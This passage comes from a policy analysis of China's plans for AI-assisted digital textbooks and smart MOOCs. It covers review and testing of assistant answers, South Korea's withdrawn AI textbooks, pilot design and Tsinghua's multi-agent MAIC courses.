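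Universities have more freedom, because publishers and teaching teams choose the topics and write the books, and the state later selects some of them for national recognition. The ministry's *关于开展普通高等教育本科国家级规划教材推荐工作的通知* (2025) invited nominations for about 2,000 national-level undergraduate textbooks. The lead editor's institution and the publisher each review a nominated book's political, ideological and academic content. Publishers must review every digital resource to textbook standard and keep it on a public platform they control. The ministry encourages but does not require knowledge graphs and similar maps of abilities.

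Vocational colleges also work with publishers, but companies and changing job requirements matter more. A cost accounting textbook may need updating for new accounting software or tax rules long before a mathematics textbook needs a new edition. In *职业教育教材管理的逻辑演进、现实困境及优化路径* (2026), 徐晔, 张宇 and 李健 describe the management of vocational textbooks as a shifting balance between government and market.

### Reviewing answers that differ for each pupil

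Suppose the tea chapter includes the reviewed statement that tea can reduce the absorption of iron from plant foods. A student who takes iron tablets asks the assistant whether green tea is safe. The assistant finds the right passage and replies that it is fine to drink tea an hour after the tablet. That advice may or may not be sound, but it is not in the book and no reviewer has seen it. Another student who asks the same question may get a different answer.

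The main difficulty with AI in a textbook is that reviewers approve fixed text, which then reaches every reader, but an assistant's answers vary. They depend on the question, the earlier conversation, the passages the assistant retrieves, the model and often some randomness in how the model picks words. The ministry's nomination rules for university textbooks, for example, require publishers to upload the complete digital content or provide a link and account through which reviewers can view all of it. Reviewers can check 200 videos this way, but they can only sample what an assistant might write.

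In *数字教材赋能教育强国建设的价值、图景与实践* (2026), 李林活 and 沈萍霞 argue that digital textbooks remain textbooks however far their boundaries extend, so the principle "whatever is compiled must be reviewed" still applies. They want state-led review, clear responsibilities and traceable production. This is hard to disagree with for fixed content, but it is unclear what reviewers should approve when answers are generated.

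Calling the assistant a separate tool would avoid the question. *教科用図書検定調査審議会第１部会（国語）における主な御意見* records a 2026 discussion of a similar boundary among members of Japan's textbook-screening council. One opinion was that AI would be hard to put in textbooks because nobody can yet ensure its accuracy. Another was that material only loosely connected to the curriculum should count as teaching material rather than textbook content. The distinction helps officials, but a ten-year-old who sees the textbook and the assistant in the same window will probably trust both.

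The most obvious remedy is to restrict the assistant to reviewed material. In the strictest version, it only quotes passages or chooses from answers that experts have approved. Reviewers can check everything it might show, although it may still show the wrong passage. But it cannot rephrase an explanation for a confused pupil, which is one of the main reasons to want an assistant.

If the assistant is allowed to write its own answers from the passages, reviewers lose that certainty. A book with 500 passages has more than 20 million possible combinations of three, before counting the different ways the model could word each one. A combination can be misleading even when each passage in it is correct, as with tea and iron tablets.

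Testing a sample of answers is more realistic. The association's *高等教育数字教材质量要求与检测* (2025) already proposes that inspectors check a representative part of a book and treat its error rate as that of the whole. To test an assistant, inspectors need to know which questions pupils will ask, and they have to ask each one several times. If 1,000 tested answers contain no serious error, inspectors can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 0.3%.

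An upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of serious errors is reassuring for one university course but much less so for a national service. If a tenth of pupils used the service once a day, it would give 22 million answers, and a 0.3% error rate would mean 66,000 serious errors every day. Inspectors would need about 66 million flawless test answers to lower the upper limit to one serious error a day.

Logs help reviewers find errors after release. A useful log records the question, the retrieved passages, the versions of the book and model, and the answer. If a reviewer needs 20 seconds per answer and works eight hours a day, about 150 reviewers could read 1% of each day's 22 million answers. They would find common faults quickly but miss most rare ones. Corrections would also come after the pupil had read the mistake, and the logs contain children's data.

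The publisher also has to repeat its tests when the model changes. A supplier can update the model without any change to the book's pages, so the publisher should give the text, the model, its instructions and the retrieval index separate version numbers, and rerun a fixed set of questions whenever one of them changes. Keeping an approved model for years would save work, but pupils would be stuck with its known faults while better models were available.

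Article 16 of the action plan calls for a stronger security review of education models. Such a review could keep a dangerous model out of schools, but it would do little to establish whether the assistant explains the colour of black tea correctly. Subject experts would need to check that explanation against the book.

*Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* describes a different approach in Britain, where Oak National Academy's AI tool helps teachers plan lessons. A teacher can read the generated text before a class sees it, which is safer than sending answers straight to pupils, but the tool doesn't help a pupil who is stuck on homework in the evening.

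For a first school pilot under Article 12, the strict version seems best, with an assistant that quotes approved passages and offers hints that experts wrote in advance. It would be less impressive than a tutor that writes its own answers, but the ministry could approve it using methods much like its present ones. Universities can reasonably try freer assistants sooner, since their students are adults and a lecturer can more easily correct a particular course.

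### Copyright and updating

Digital books are cheap to copy, and 陈永刚 notes that publishers find piracy expensive to fight. The proposed remedies are to register original work, state the terms of use, keep the book in a closed system and improve its security. But a closed system makes it harder for teachers to adapt a chapter or move it to another platform.

The association's university draft calls for a publishing contract with terms on ownership, publishing rights, duties and payment, but it places the signing after the book and its media are finished, when a dispute would be expensive. For an AI-assisted book, the parties should agree much earlier on whether the publisher may use the text to train a model or only let an assistant retrieve passages from it. They also need permission for every borrowed video. The tea textbook draws heavily on online course resources, and a university that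 filmed a lecture for a free course may not have agreed to its use in a commercial book.

*Pathways for Innovation Development of Digital Textbooks in Higher Education in China* (Tan, 2024) presents easy updating, one of the main attractions of digital textbooks, as an advantage over print, though Tan works for Higher Education Press, which sells digital textbooks. 陈永刚 writes that many publishers invest heavily in making digital textbooks but then neglect their operation, and that some publish large numbers of titles simply to occupy the market.

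Even a small correction can involve a lot of work. If new research changes what the tea chapter should say about health, the editor has to revise the passage, the narration, the practice questions and perhaps the knowledge graph, and then rebuild the assistant's index. Otherwise the assistant may keep quoting the old claim after the page is corrected. The association's school draft requires a new version number and update date after each change, and publishers have to store the released copy separately from the working copy.

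Approval rules also affect how willing publishers are to update their textbooks. The ministry generally wants nominated undergraduate textbooks to have been in use for at least two years, but it counts time across editions, so publishers can revise a book without starting the two years again. Updates to school textbooks are harder to regulate, because requiring full approval for every correction would leave pupils with known errors for longer, while letting publishers change anything could make the original approval almost meaningless. A fast route for correcting spelling, broken links and clear factual errors would help, with full review for changes to explanations or to the assistant.

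### The ministry's 2026 research call

The ministry is still looking for answers to many of these questions. On 9 April 2026, one day before it posted the action plan, it invited proposals for research on courses and textbooks in *关于组织申报2026年度教育部大中小学课程教材研究项目的通知*. One of the seven suggested topics for major projects is how to build and use digital textbooks in schools. It has four tasks:

- analyse the core features and functions of a school digital textbook;
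- work out how schools could use such books on a large scale, collect typical cases and write a guide to development and use;
- examine the risks at each stage of production and propose a plan for steady introduction;
- create a system for evaluating both the making of the books and the results of using them.

This list is basic for a format that has had national standards since 2022. The standards cover how publishers should describe, inspect and publish a digital textbook. The ministry evidently still wants to know what the book should do, how schools should use it and how to tell whether it has worked. The description does not name AI assistants, so a research team could complete all four tasks and say very little about AI-generated answers.

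Other topics in the call are more relevant. One major project would produce guides for developing textbooks in the age of AI and propose a suitable way to manage them. Another, on AI as a school and university subject, includes pilot development of digital textbooks. A smaller project would build AI tools to assess the quality of textbooks and teaching cases. These tools might save reviewers time on fixed content, but they would also need to be tested.

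Major projects receive 500,000 to 800,000 yuan each, which is enough for a small research team to interview publishers, study a few schools and write a guide, but not to run a large trial. A call for vocational colleges, 教育部信息化教指委's *关于申报2026年度数字教材与AI通识教材建设应用研究课题的通知* (2026), offers grants of at most 20,000 yuan for research on topics including quality standards, review procedures and updating. The grants are funded by Posts & Telecom Press, which also helped to lead the drafting of the association's university publishing standard and so has an interest in what the researchers recommend.

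Applications for the ministry's projects closed on 1 June, and major projects last two or three years. If the teams began work in the autumn of 2026, they would finish their guides and evaluation methods between late 2028 and late 2029. Publishers that join the pilots before then will have to write their own rules for testing an assistant, and the ministry will have to judge the first books without the evaluation system it has commissioned.

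## Testing digital textbooks before wide use

The ministry's research teams are unlikely to finish their evaluation system before late 2028, but pilot schools can measure most of what matters without it. South Korea put AI textbooks into schools in March 2025 without piloting them, and its parliament removed their textbook status five months later.

### What a pilot has to find out

| Question | Useful measure | Poor substitute |
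|---|---|---|
| Do pupils understand as much as they do from print? | Scores on the same test after reading on paper and on screen | Pupils' own ratings |
| How much of the lesson goes on the subject? | Minutes spent on the subject, on logging in and on other apps | Total time the book is open |
| Do teachers keep using it? | Share still using it each week in the second term | Number trained or registered |
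| Does it harm eyesight? | Eye tests at the start and end of the year, and total screen time | Correct font sizes |
| Can pupils use it at home? | Share who opened the set pages in the evening | Households with a television or phone |
| What does it cost? | Full cost per regular user, including devices and support | Subscription price |

Japan regularly surveys schools about many of these points. *成果報告書* (ABeam Consulting, 2026), written for the education ministry, reports a survey of 9,037 teachers and about 42,000 pupils who had received digital textbooks from the state. The share of teachers who used the digital book in every lesson rose from 4.9% in 2022 to 28.4% in 2025. Freezing, slow page-turning and logins bothered 37.8% of teachers, down from 53.3%. Of the 5,984 teachers who reported when they still used paper, 52.8% cited writing in the book and looking back at those notes. Only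 1.3% had no use for paper, so a first pilot should probably add the digital book to the printed one rather than replace it.

Pupils who always used the digital book were the most likely to agree strongly that they understood their lessons. But pupils who never used it agreed strongly more often than those who used it in about half of their lessons. If the book improved understanding, strong agreement would probably rise more steadily with use. Perhaps the most enthusiastic teachers use the book most, and their pupils would report good understanding with any book.

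The survey also asked about posture and keeping the eyes at least 30 cm from the book. Depending on the question and age group, 29% to 40% of pupils reported a problem, compared with 41% to 53% a year earlier. These answers describe pupils' habits but don't measure their eyesight. Short-sightedness develops slowly, so a one-term pilot could easily miss it.

Guidance on screen time restricts what a Chinese pilot can test. China's 2018 plan against short-sightedness recommends that screens take up no more than 30% of teaching time and that homework normally be on paper. In a day of six 40-minute lessons, 30% is 72 minutes. If every subject had a digital textbook, pupils could use each one for about 12 minutes a lesson.

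### Reading on paper and on screens

A large meta-analysis, which pooled earlier studies comparing paper and screen reading, found that people understood texts better on paper. NCM's *The advantages of print vs. digital reading* (2018), a summary from Sweden's national centre for mathematics education, lists time limits and the type of text as conditions that affected the gap. The advantage of paper had also grown since 2000, which counts against the idea that it will disappear as children grow up with screens.

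The gap between paper and screen scores was about 0.2 standard deviations, but most of the early studies used desktop or laptop computers. Meta-analyses published in 2024 covered 49 studies of handheld devices such as tablets and e-readers. They found a gap of 0.11 when different people read in each format and 0.10 when the same people tried both. A pupil who would score in the middle on paper would fall to about the 45th percentile on a tablet. That loss is small for one pupil, but it matters if a whole country changes format.

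According to EdCentral, a British digest of education research, earlier reviews found the disadvantage particularly under time pressure and with expository texts, which explain facts and ideas. Both conditions are common in school. A science chapter is mostly exposition, and a teacher may give the class five minutes to read it.

These studies mostly compare similar text in two formats, so they don't show whether a digital textbook with animations and hints is worse than print. A pilot should test whether these extra features make up for the small disadvantage of reading on a screen. It could compare a printed chapter, the same pages on a screen and the full digital version. If only the full version produces better results than print, the added features are probably responsible.

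Research on leisure reading is less relevant because children choose their own leisure reading but not their textbooks. *A Meta-Analysis on the Relationship Between Leisure Digital Reading Habits* (Altamura, Vargas and Salmerón, 2023) found a small average relationship between leisure digital reading and comprehension across 469,564 participants.

A pilot must be large to detect a small difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.11 standard deviations, researchers would need about 1,300 pupils in each group if they could assign pupils individually. But schools usually have to assign whole classes. With 40 pupils per class and 15% of the variation in scores lying between classes, each group would need almost 9,000 pupils, or about 220 classes.

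A cheaper test would have every pupil read one chapter on paper and another on screen, with the formats swapped for half the pupils. If pupils' scores on the two chapters correlate at 0.7, about 400 pupils would be enough. This is a good test of reading, but it cannot show how eyesight or teaching changes over a year.

### What Chinese pilots have reported

Reports from Shanghai and Guangdong mostly give numbers of schools, pupils and resources. 文汇报 (2024) reported that eight pilot schools in Shanghai's Xuhui district were working on nine subjects across three stages of schooling. Teachers there use digital assistants to prepare lessons, teach and help with homework. A separate scheme offers 20 minutes of recorded revision and 20 minutes of questions to over 2,000 pupils at 12 lower-secondary schools. The newspaper describes teaching as more efficient and precise but gives no test scores.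 Neither programme was a trial of digital textbooks alone.

Guangdong's education department is promoting digital textbooks in teaching and collecting good examples under its 2026 notice on teachers' digital skills (广东省教育厅, 2026). The province has also put the national schools platform on television for its 28.7 million students (Newsgd, *Guangdong launches world's largest quality education platform on TV portal*). This could help families without a spare computer watch lessons, but a television is a poor substitute for a digital textbook because a child can't easily write notes or answer exercises on it.

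The national AI pilots are broader, with seven eastern provinces, 20 cities and prefectures further west, 18 universities and 509 base schools for AI education, according to 环球网. An adviser to the ministry cited a school in Yinchuan where 67% of pupils markedly improved their listening and speaking with an AI companion. Some of these pupils would have improved in ordinary lessons, and the report mentions no comparison group.

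Wang Wenliang (2026), of Lanzhou Bowen College of Science and Technology, says low acceptance among teachers and students is a main difficulty with digital textbooks at ordinary universities. The school pilots could face the same problem.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

In January 2023, South Korea's government announced a 2025 launch for textbooks meant to analyse each pupil's level and pace, adapt the teaching and give teachers data on progress. The education ministry never ran a pilot, and state auditors found that it had made the decision in seven internal meetings, without asking outsiders. Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection* reports that publishers received development guidelines in August 2023 but key technical standards only in December, so they had to redesign their systems.

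The schedule was also short. A South Korean lawmaker, Kang Kyung-sook, told parliament that printed textbooks took 18 months to develop, nine to review and six to prepare for schools. The AI textbooks had 12 months for development, three for review and three for preparation, according to Rest of World, a news site about technology outside the West.

The ministry responded to some concerns. In November 2024 it dropped Korean language and home economics from the plan and delayed social studies and science, as Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbooks Excluded from Korean Language and Technology & Home Economics* reported. It also planned to spend $760 million over three years to train teachers in digital technology, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). In January 2025, under pressure from parliament, it let schools decide whether to adopt the books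 that year.

The books came into use in March for English, mathematics and computer science in some grades, and about 37% of schools took part in the first semester. Use varied widely by region. In conservative Daegu, 98% of schools used a book in at least one subject, compared with 8% in more liberal Sejong, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation.

Even in schools that had chosen the books, few pupils used them regularly. An average of 8.1% used them on more than ten days between March and May, and 60% never logged in. The auditors also surveyed 513 English and mathematics teachers at participating schools and found that 85.5% had never used the books or had stopped. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that the AI textbook was just a digital copy of the printed one, with little benefit.

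Teachers, pupils and parents also complained of factual errors, privacy risks, extra work and more screen time. One high school pupil told Rest of World that technical problems had delayed all his classes and that the lessons did not match his level. But a primary teacher near Seoul found that the books saved time and helped weaker pupils.

Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025) reported a more favourable survey from the publishers, in which more than 75% of teachers who actively used the books found them useful. This is compatible with the audit, because teachers who dislike a textbook tend to stop using it. If the 75% applied to the 14.5% of teachers in the auditors' survey who kept using the books, satisfied users would make up only about 11% of the whole group.

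According to Herald Business' *Publishers sue state over AI textbook reversal*, the auditors put public spending on preparation at 1.41 trillion won, or about $1 billion, from 2023 to 2025. Publishers estimated that they had invested another 800 billion won. The ministry forecast subscription fees totaling about 2.8 trillion won by 2028, and it had not consulted regional education offices before telling them to pay these fees.

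On 4 August 2025, South Korea's parliament limited the legal definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books. Choi (2025), in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, reports that the amendment excluded learning support software that uses "intelligent information technology". Schools could still use the AI books as supplementary material, but without the basis for state funding. One forecast was that use would fall to 2–3% of schools, but 19% (2,095 schools) were signed up in the autumn semester.

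About 5,000 employees of publishers and technology companies had rallied against the change in July, according to Hong's *AI textbook publishers sue government for damages, three years after policy launch* (2026). Publishers filed a constitutional complaint in November 2025, and more than ten of them sued for about 200 billion won in damages in June 2026. In July, a Seoul court dismissed a suit by Chunjae and YBM against voluntary adoption, and the publishers were considering an appeal, according to 이데일리's *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"* (2026). In August, the same court dismissed Chunjae's suit over the official subscription fee, 박민경 (2026) reported for Newspim.

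Companies have cut staff and research. Visang Education spent 37.3% less on research in the first three quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, and i-Scream Media spent 66% less, although sales and profits rose at both companies. The technology newspaper 전자신문 (2026) reported these figures in late November and found no new government programme to support the industry.

South Korean schools still use AI. In a survey of 1,659 teachers, 62.9% used generative AI in lessons and assessment (Financial News, *6 out of 10 teachers use generative AI*, 2026). The ministry now has teachers writing textbooks for 16 AI-related subjects, which will reach classrooms in March 2028 (South Korea's Ministry of Education, 2026). These are textbooks about AI, not a new version of the earlier books. Teachers seem to have rejected the earlier textbooks and the way they were introduced, rather than AI as a whole.

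### How far the case applies to China

Some of South Korea's trouble was political. President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had championed the books, declared martial law in December 2024 and lost office in April 2025. His successor had campaigned against the policy. A publisher's executive told Rest of World that the issue had become too politicised. Teachers may also have been unwilling to learn a system that the next government might abolish.

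But politics doesn't fully explain the low use, because the auditors' figures come from schools that had chosen the books and cover the months before parliament changed the law. China's ministry is much less likely to face a sudden reversal in parliament, but it could still produce textbooks that pupils don't use.

Article 12 avoids South Korea's worst mistake by starting with a pilot. It also does not guarantee publishers a compulsory market, so they have less reason to invest heavily before anyone knows whether the books work. But a pilot is useful only if officials are willing to change or stop it. A ministry that recruits keen schools and collects their best lessons could run a pilot for years without learning much about ordinary classrooms.

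Because the ministry controls both textbook review and the national platform, it can set technical standards before publishers start, provide one login for every book and see whether pupils return to a book each week. But the same ministry would approve the book, host it and judge its success. In South Korea, parliament requested the audit that revealed the low use. An outside research team should receive the usage logs from any Chinese pilot and be free to publish bad results.

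South Korea's funding problem applies more directly to China. The action plan sets no budget for digital textbooks, so counties could end up paying for a central decision, as South Korea's regional offices nearly did. Low use also raises the cost per regular user. At around 50,000 won per pupil, with 8.1% of pupils using the book on more than ten days, a school would pay over 600,000 won for each pupil who used it that often.

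### Early signs of failure

Low use in the first month is not enough to condemn a textbook. Japan's digital textbooks would have looked like a failure in 2022, when fewer than one teacher in twenty used them in every lesson. The reasons for low use and the direction of change are more informative:

- **Pupils never open the book.** If more than a quarter still haven't logged in after a month, the school should find out whether the cause is devices, passwords or teachers who don't assign it.
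- **Teachers try it and stop.** This is worse than a slow start, because these teachers already know how the book works.
- **Teachers see no benefit over print.** Engineers can fix freezing and logins, but this complaint means that the authors have to redesign the book.
- **Use drops when nobody is checking.** A school that uses the book only for inspections and demonstration lessons has not really adopted it.
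- **Technical rules keep changing.** Publishers then spend their time rebuilding systems instead of correcting content.
- **Officials stop publishing weekly use.** If they report only the number of participating schools, outsiders can no longer tell whether pupils open the book.

The one-quarter threshold is a judgement, not an established standard, and the organisers of a pilot could reasonably choose another. They should set the threshold before the first lesson and name the person who can stop the trial. Pupils should keep their printed textbooks throughout, so that a class can return to them the next morning if the trial stops.

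## Turning an online course into a smart MOOC

A smart MOOC needs only the normal content review, not the pilot required for a digital textbook. Most teams will start from a course they already have. Xu Xiaofei (2019) of Harbin Institute of Technology counted about 12,500 MOOCs in Chinese and more than 207 million enrolments, or roughly 16,000 per course, in *高校在线开放课程联盟联席会工作报告*, a report to an alliance of Chinese universities.

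A teacher would need about 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, to give each of 16,000 learners one minute of attention. In practice, everyone gets the same videos in the same order, and most feedback comes from a forum or from a quiz that marks answers right or wrong.

Many learners also drop out. *From MOOC to MAIC* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2024), a paper on Tsinghua University's AI-taught courses, describes low completion and weak results as persistent problems of online learning. It cites an MIT study that points to the lack of continuous guidance and personal support. China's enrolment total and the national platform's visit count do not show how many learners finished.

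### What counts as a smart MOOC

The action plan does not define a smart MOOC, but Xu has proposed a definition. He and John Impagliazzo of Hofstra University are editing a special issue on smart MOOCs, due in March 2027. In Frontiers of Digital Education's *Call for Papers*, they describe a smart MOOC as an open online course that upgrades a traditional MOOC with technologies such as AI, big data and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). The purpose is "mass customized learning", which means adapting a course to each person while still teaching very large numbers of people.

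They list five forms but do not define each one. The table gives the most natural reading of the names.

| Form | What changes for the learner |
|---|---|
| Digital-human MOOC | An artificial presenter gives the lectures |
| Intelligent and interactive MOOC | The course responds to what the learner does |
| Agent-based MOOC | AI agents teach, answer questions or act as classmates |
| Virtual-reality MOOC | The learner practises in a simulated place, such as a laboratory |
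| Open metaverse course | Learners meet in a shared virtual world |

These forms overlap, but some help more than others with the weaknesses of ordinary MOOCs. A university could meet Xu's definition with either a digital presenter that reads the old lectures or an agent that answers questions. The presenter would still leave students with a single path through the course and little feedback, while the agent would address at least one of these problems.

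The categories are also changing quickly. In *从MOOC到IMOOC再到OMC*, 徐晓飞 and 苏小红 (2024) expected MOOCs to develop first into intelligent, interactive virtual courses and then into metaverse courses. Two years later, virtual reality and agents each have their own category. If an official sets targets for particular types of course, the list of categories may change before the courses are finished.

A second group, the Global MOOC and Online Education Alliance, uses a stricter definition. The alliance, whose board Tsinghua's president chairs, launched "Intelligent MOOCs" in Mexico City in December 2025. According to its *2025 Global MOOC and Online Education Conference held in Mexico* (2025), such a course uses intelligent technologies to reshape the whole process of teaching, learning, management and assessment, so adding a chatbot to an old lecture series would not qualify. Tsinghua's course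 on chemical engineering thermodynamics was in the first batch.

The Chinese journal *Computer Education* (计算机教育) published a Smart MOOC Action Declaration (智慧慕课行动宣言) in its first issue of 2026. *数字化学习资源建设动态追踪* (2026), a digest on the website of the Open University of China, lists the declaration without an author. The most likely issuer is the Consortium of Online Open Course Alliance of Chinese Universities, which received Xu's 2019 report. Its annual meeting, which a computer education alliance helped to organise, took place in Wuhan on 13 December 2025, with smart MOOCs as the theme and about 600 participants from 28 MOOC alliances. But the account of the meeting by NERC-EBD (2026), an educational data centre at Central China Normal University, does not mention a declaration, so the link is an inference. The Mexico City Declaration, which the global alliance released in December 2025,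 is a separate document, on higher education and AI.

Article 12 of the action plan lists smart MOOCs, digital textbooks and virtual experiments as separate instructions, and a course can be a smart MOOC without the other two. The Open University digest, however, also describes the plan as calling for smart MOOCs that combine digital textbooks with virtual experiments.

### Converting a course step by step

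In *智慧课程构建*, 沈火明, 龚晖 and 富海鹰 (2025) describe how their team at two universities in Sichuan rebuilt an engineering mechanics course that had been online since 2014. They cover most of the steps a conversion needs. A hypothetical lecture on binary search, from a computational thinking course, illustrates each step. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle item and discarding the half that cannot contain the target, so searching 1,000 names takes at most ten checks.

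The team first divides the lecture into knowledge points and links them in a graph, as the makers of the tea textbook would. One point is that the list must be in order, and another is that each check removes half of the remaining items. 沈火明 and colleagues add a problem graph, which shows students the background to the knowledge, and an ability graph, which shows how to apply it. For binary search, an ability might be to look at a list of customers and decide whether the method would work on it.

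The next step is to prepare the slides and scripts. The Sichuan team's AI tools can generate slides from the syllabus for teachers to download and revise. A team with an old MOOC should also give the model its lecture transcripts, because they contain the examples and warnings that a good teacher has collected over the years, which a syllabus leaves out.

A digital presenter can then deliver the script. The Sichuan team made two kinds, one modelled on real teachers and one invented, and produced videos for the entire course. QR codes in the digital textbook link to the videos. The main practical benefit is easier corrections. If the script gives the wrong number of checks for 1,000 names, the team can change one sentence and generate that part of the video again, without booking a studio or matching the lecturer's clothes to the earlier footage. But the university needs a written agreement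 with the lecturer about the use of their face and voice, including what happens when they move to another job.

The tutor agent can use retrieval as a textbook assistant does, but it also needs the learner's position in the video. A question like "why did we throw away the left half?" contains almost nothing to search for. If the tutor receives the current slide and the last minute of the script with the question, it can find the right example.

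To adapt the path, the program estimates what each learner knows. One common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, updates a probability after every answer. Suppose that:

- the program starts with a 50% chance that a student understands why the list must be sorted;
- a student who understands answers correctly 90% of the time;
- a student who does not understand guesses correctly 25% of the time.

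After one correct answer, the probability that the student understands is 0.5 × 0.9 divided by (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25), or about 78%. A second correct answer raises it to about 93%. A wrong first answer lowers it to about 12%. This version leaves out learning between questions, which the full method includes. If the team sets the threshold for moving on at 90%, a student needs two correct answers in a row at the start, and one who makes a mistake needs more. An adaptive course therefore needs several questions on every point, or students will see the same ones again and remember the answers.

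Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but they show little about how a student reached the answer. This matters in mechanics, where two mistakes can cancel out and produce the right number. The Sichuan team built its own platform to mark calculations, proofs, drawings and tables. The team also made 31 virtual experiments and a system that marks students' reports on them. In the computing course, the equivalent would be to run a student's program on several lists, including an empty one.

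Finally, the teaching team checks everything and tries the course with a few classes. The Sichuan team has been testing its newer design, which combines a knowledge graph with AI tools, at Southwest Jiaotong University since 2023 and at Chengdu University of Information Technology since 2024. 沈火明 and colleagues call the results significant but give no test scores or completion rates.

Much of their teaching also still happens on campus, so someone taking the course from another city gets only part of it. The older of their two designs puts lectures, interaction and homework online but keeps group projects, experiments and exams in person. In the newer one, students watch videos beforehand and the teacher uses the AI tools in class.

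The plan requires smart MOOCs (智慧慕课), but Chinese universities often write about "smart courses" (智慧课程), which may be open only to their own students. Before counting a smart course as a smart MOOC in reporting under Article 12, an official should try to enrol in it from outside the university and reach the final test.

### How Tsinghua's MAIC runs a lesson

Tsinghua's Massive AI-empowered Course (MAIC) goes further than the Sichuan design. AI agents conduct the whole lesson, and the student is the only human in the virtual classroom.

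The teacher uploads a set of slides, and the system prepares them in two stages that Yu and colleagues call Read and Plan. In the first, a model that handles both text and images extracts the words and pictures from each slide, then writes a description of it. A further step arranges the main ideas of the whole set in a tree. The researchers used GPT-4V for this, which newer models have long since surpassed.

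In the second stage, another model writes the lecture script. It uses the images and the earlier slides as well as the text of the current slide, so it can refer back to an example. The system treats everything that happens in class as an action with two parts:

T = (type, value)

An action's type might be ShowFile, ReadScript or AskQuestion, and its value is the slide, passage or question. In the binary search lecture, the system could show the sorted list, read two sentences about the middle item, and then ask which half to discard. Markers in the script indicate when the teacher agent should take each action. Yu and colleagues require instructors to check and adjust all the generated material. Instructors can also supply a voice, a teaching style and extra reading, which the agents search when they answer questions.

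A student then joins a class with an AI teacher, an AI teaching assistant and up to four AI classmates. The teacher explains and asks questions, and the assistant keeps order and stops the discussion from drifting. The original classmates were a class clown, a deep thinker, a note taker and an inquisitive student. In *Student-AI Interaction in an LLM-Empowered Learning Environment* (2025), the clown has become the "Sparker", whose job is to offer creative ideas and liven up the class.

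A hidden manager agent decides who speaks next. At each moment *t* it receives the state of the class, which consists of the material covered so far (P), the conversation so far (H) and the roles available (R). From this it chooses an agent *a* and an action T:

{P, H | R} → (a, T)

The chosen agent acts, and the system waits for a set time. When the student writes something or the time runs out, the manager decides again. There is no fixed order of speakers, so a student can interrupt the lecture at any point.

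Tsinghua University's *AI-Powered Learning* describes a discussion of aerodynamics in which a student wanted to use lift to build a flying racing car. An AI classmate joked that this was called a jet, and the AI teacher then brought them back to the lesson. The manager had to pick the joking classmate to speak first and then the teacher. If it had picked the note taker instead, the student might have received a summary of the last slide.

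Yu and colleagues tested these choices by asking experienced teachers and assistants what should have happened next at 500 real decision points from the two trial courses. The manager's choices matched theirs more often when it had a description of each agent's role, but the researchers still judged its performance "below optimal levels". Wrong choices seem to have done limited harm, because any of the agents can usually answer a reasonable question. Student ratings did not fall significantly when the researchers removed parts of the system.

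### What the MAIC trials found

Annotators rated the scripts from 1 to 5, with three people judging each slide. The table compares the scripts written by the full system, by two weaker versions of it, and by humans.

| Script | Tone | Clarity | Support for students | Match with slide | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIC | 4.00 | 4.25 | 3.57 | 4.18 | 4.00 |
| Human teacher | 4.02 | 4.07 | 3.38 | 3.98 | 3.86 |
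| MAIC without images | 3.78 | 3.73 | 3.44 | 3.51 | 3.61 |
| MAIC without earlier slides | 3.97 | 4.00 | 3.38 | 4.03 | 3.84 |

The AI's advantage over the human is small, and the measures favour the AI. Human teachers often leave the slide to tell a story or add a recent example, which lowers their score for matching the slide but may make the lecture better. None of the four measures covers factual accuracy, so a script that repeats a mistake on a slide could score very well.

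The student trials lasted over three months and covered two courses, one on AI and one on how to study at university. Yu and colleagues report more than 500 students and 100,000 records of their activity. Tsinghua University's article gives a figure of more than 700 students, but the abstract of the journal version, also called *From MOOC to MAIC*, still gives the lower one.

Students mostly liked the courses. They gave the AI teacher 4.12 out of 5 for explaining the goals and 4.03 for encouraging them to explore new ideas. But they gave it only 3.51 for feedback that helped them understand their own strengths and weaknesses, which is a poor result for a system meant to provide personal teaching. Yu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the lecture script, which was mostly the same for everyone, although the discussion around it could change with the student.

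MAIC offered an interactive mode and a "continuous" mode, in which the agents ran the class from start to finish without any input from students. Students tended to prefer the continuous mode because it did not interrupt their train of thought, so many were in effect using the smart course as a recorded lecture. One student had tried speaking in the interactive mode, got no reaction and went back to watching.

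Others made good use of the agents. Questions and requests for information made up 61% of the student activity the researchers classified, and some students said it was easier to ask an AI than to speak up in a real classroom. A sensible design would let the lecture run and stop only at a few points where an answer affects what comes next.

Tsinghua University reports that the AI-taught group did slightly better in course tests than a control group with human teachers. It doesn't give the scores or say how students were assigned to the groups, so the result is weak evidence that MAIC teaches better. The result does suggest that the AI lessons did not fail badly, which was a reasonable worry in 2024.

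The most useful figure on completion comes from the companion study, *Simulating Classroom Education with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2024). The researchers recruited over 400 university students, and 118 of them, less than 30%, finished every chapter (77 in the AI course and 41 in the study skills course). The students were volunteers who knew they were taking part in research. Only the AI course had chapter quizzes and a final exam. Students in the study skills course wrote summaries of what they had learned.

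*Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models* (2025), a later paper on MAIC, sets out a process for analysing why students leave, predicting who will leave next and intervening. MAIC has an advantage over video here because each slide is a separate unit of interaction, so a teaching team can see which slide a student left on and what the agents had just said.

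Another study, *Student Development Agent* (2025), uses AI to predict how students will develop on MAIC, so that researchers can try out a new design without exposing real students to it. In a case study, the paper tries to reproduce earlier findings. This approach could help a team discard bad ideas with little effort, but results from simulated students are poor evidence that a finished course works, because simulated students may not get bored or distracted in the same way as real ones.

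The MAIC team has also released OpenMAIC, an open-source system that turns a topic or document into an interactive lesson with slides, discussions, quizzes and simulations. It works with models from several suppliers. The team's MAIC Core code is also public, so a university can try the design without buying a complete platform, though it still has to pay for a model and check its output. Liu Zhiyuan, who led the project, told Tsinghua University that the format works best for introductory lessons and does not suit courses that teach hands-on skills.

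### Fudan's standard as a checklist

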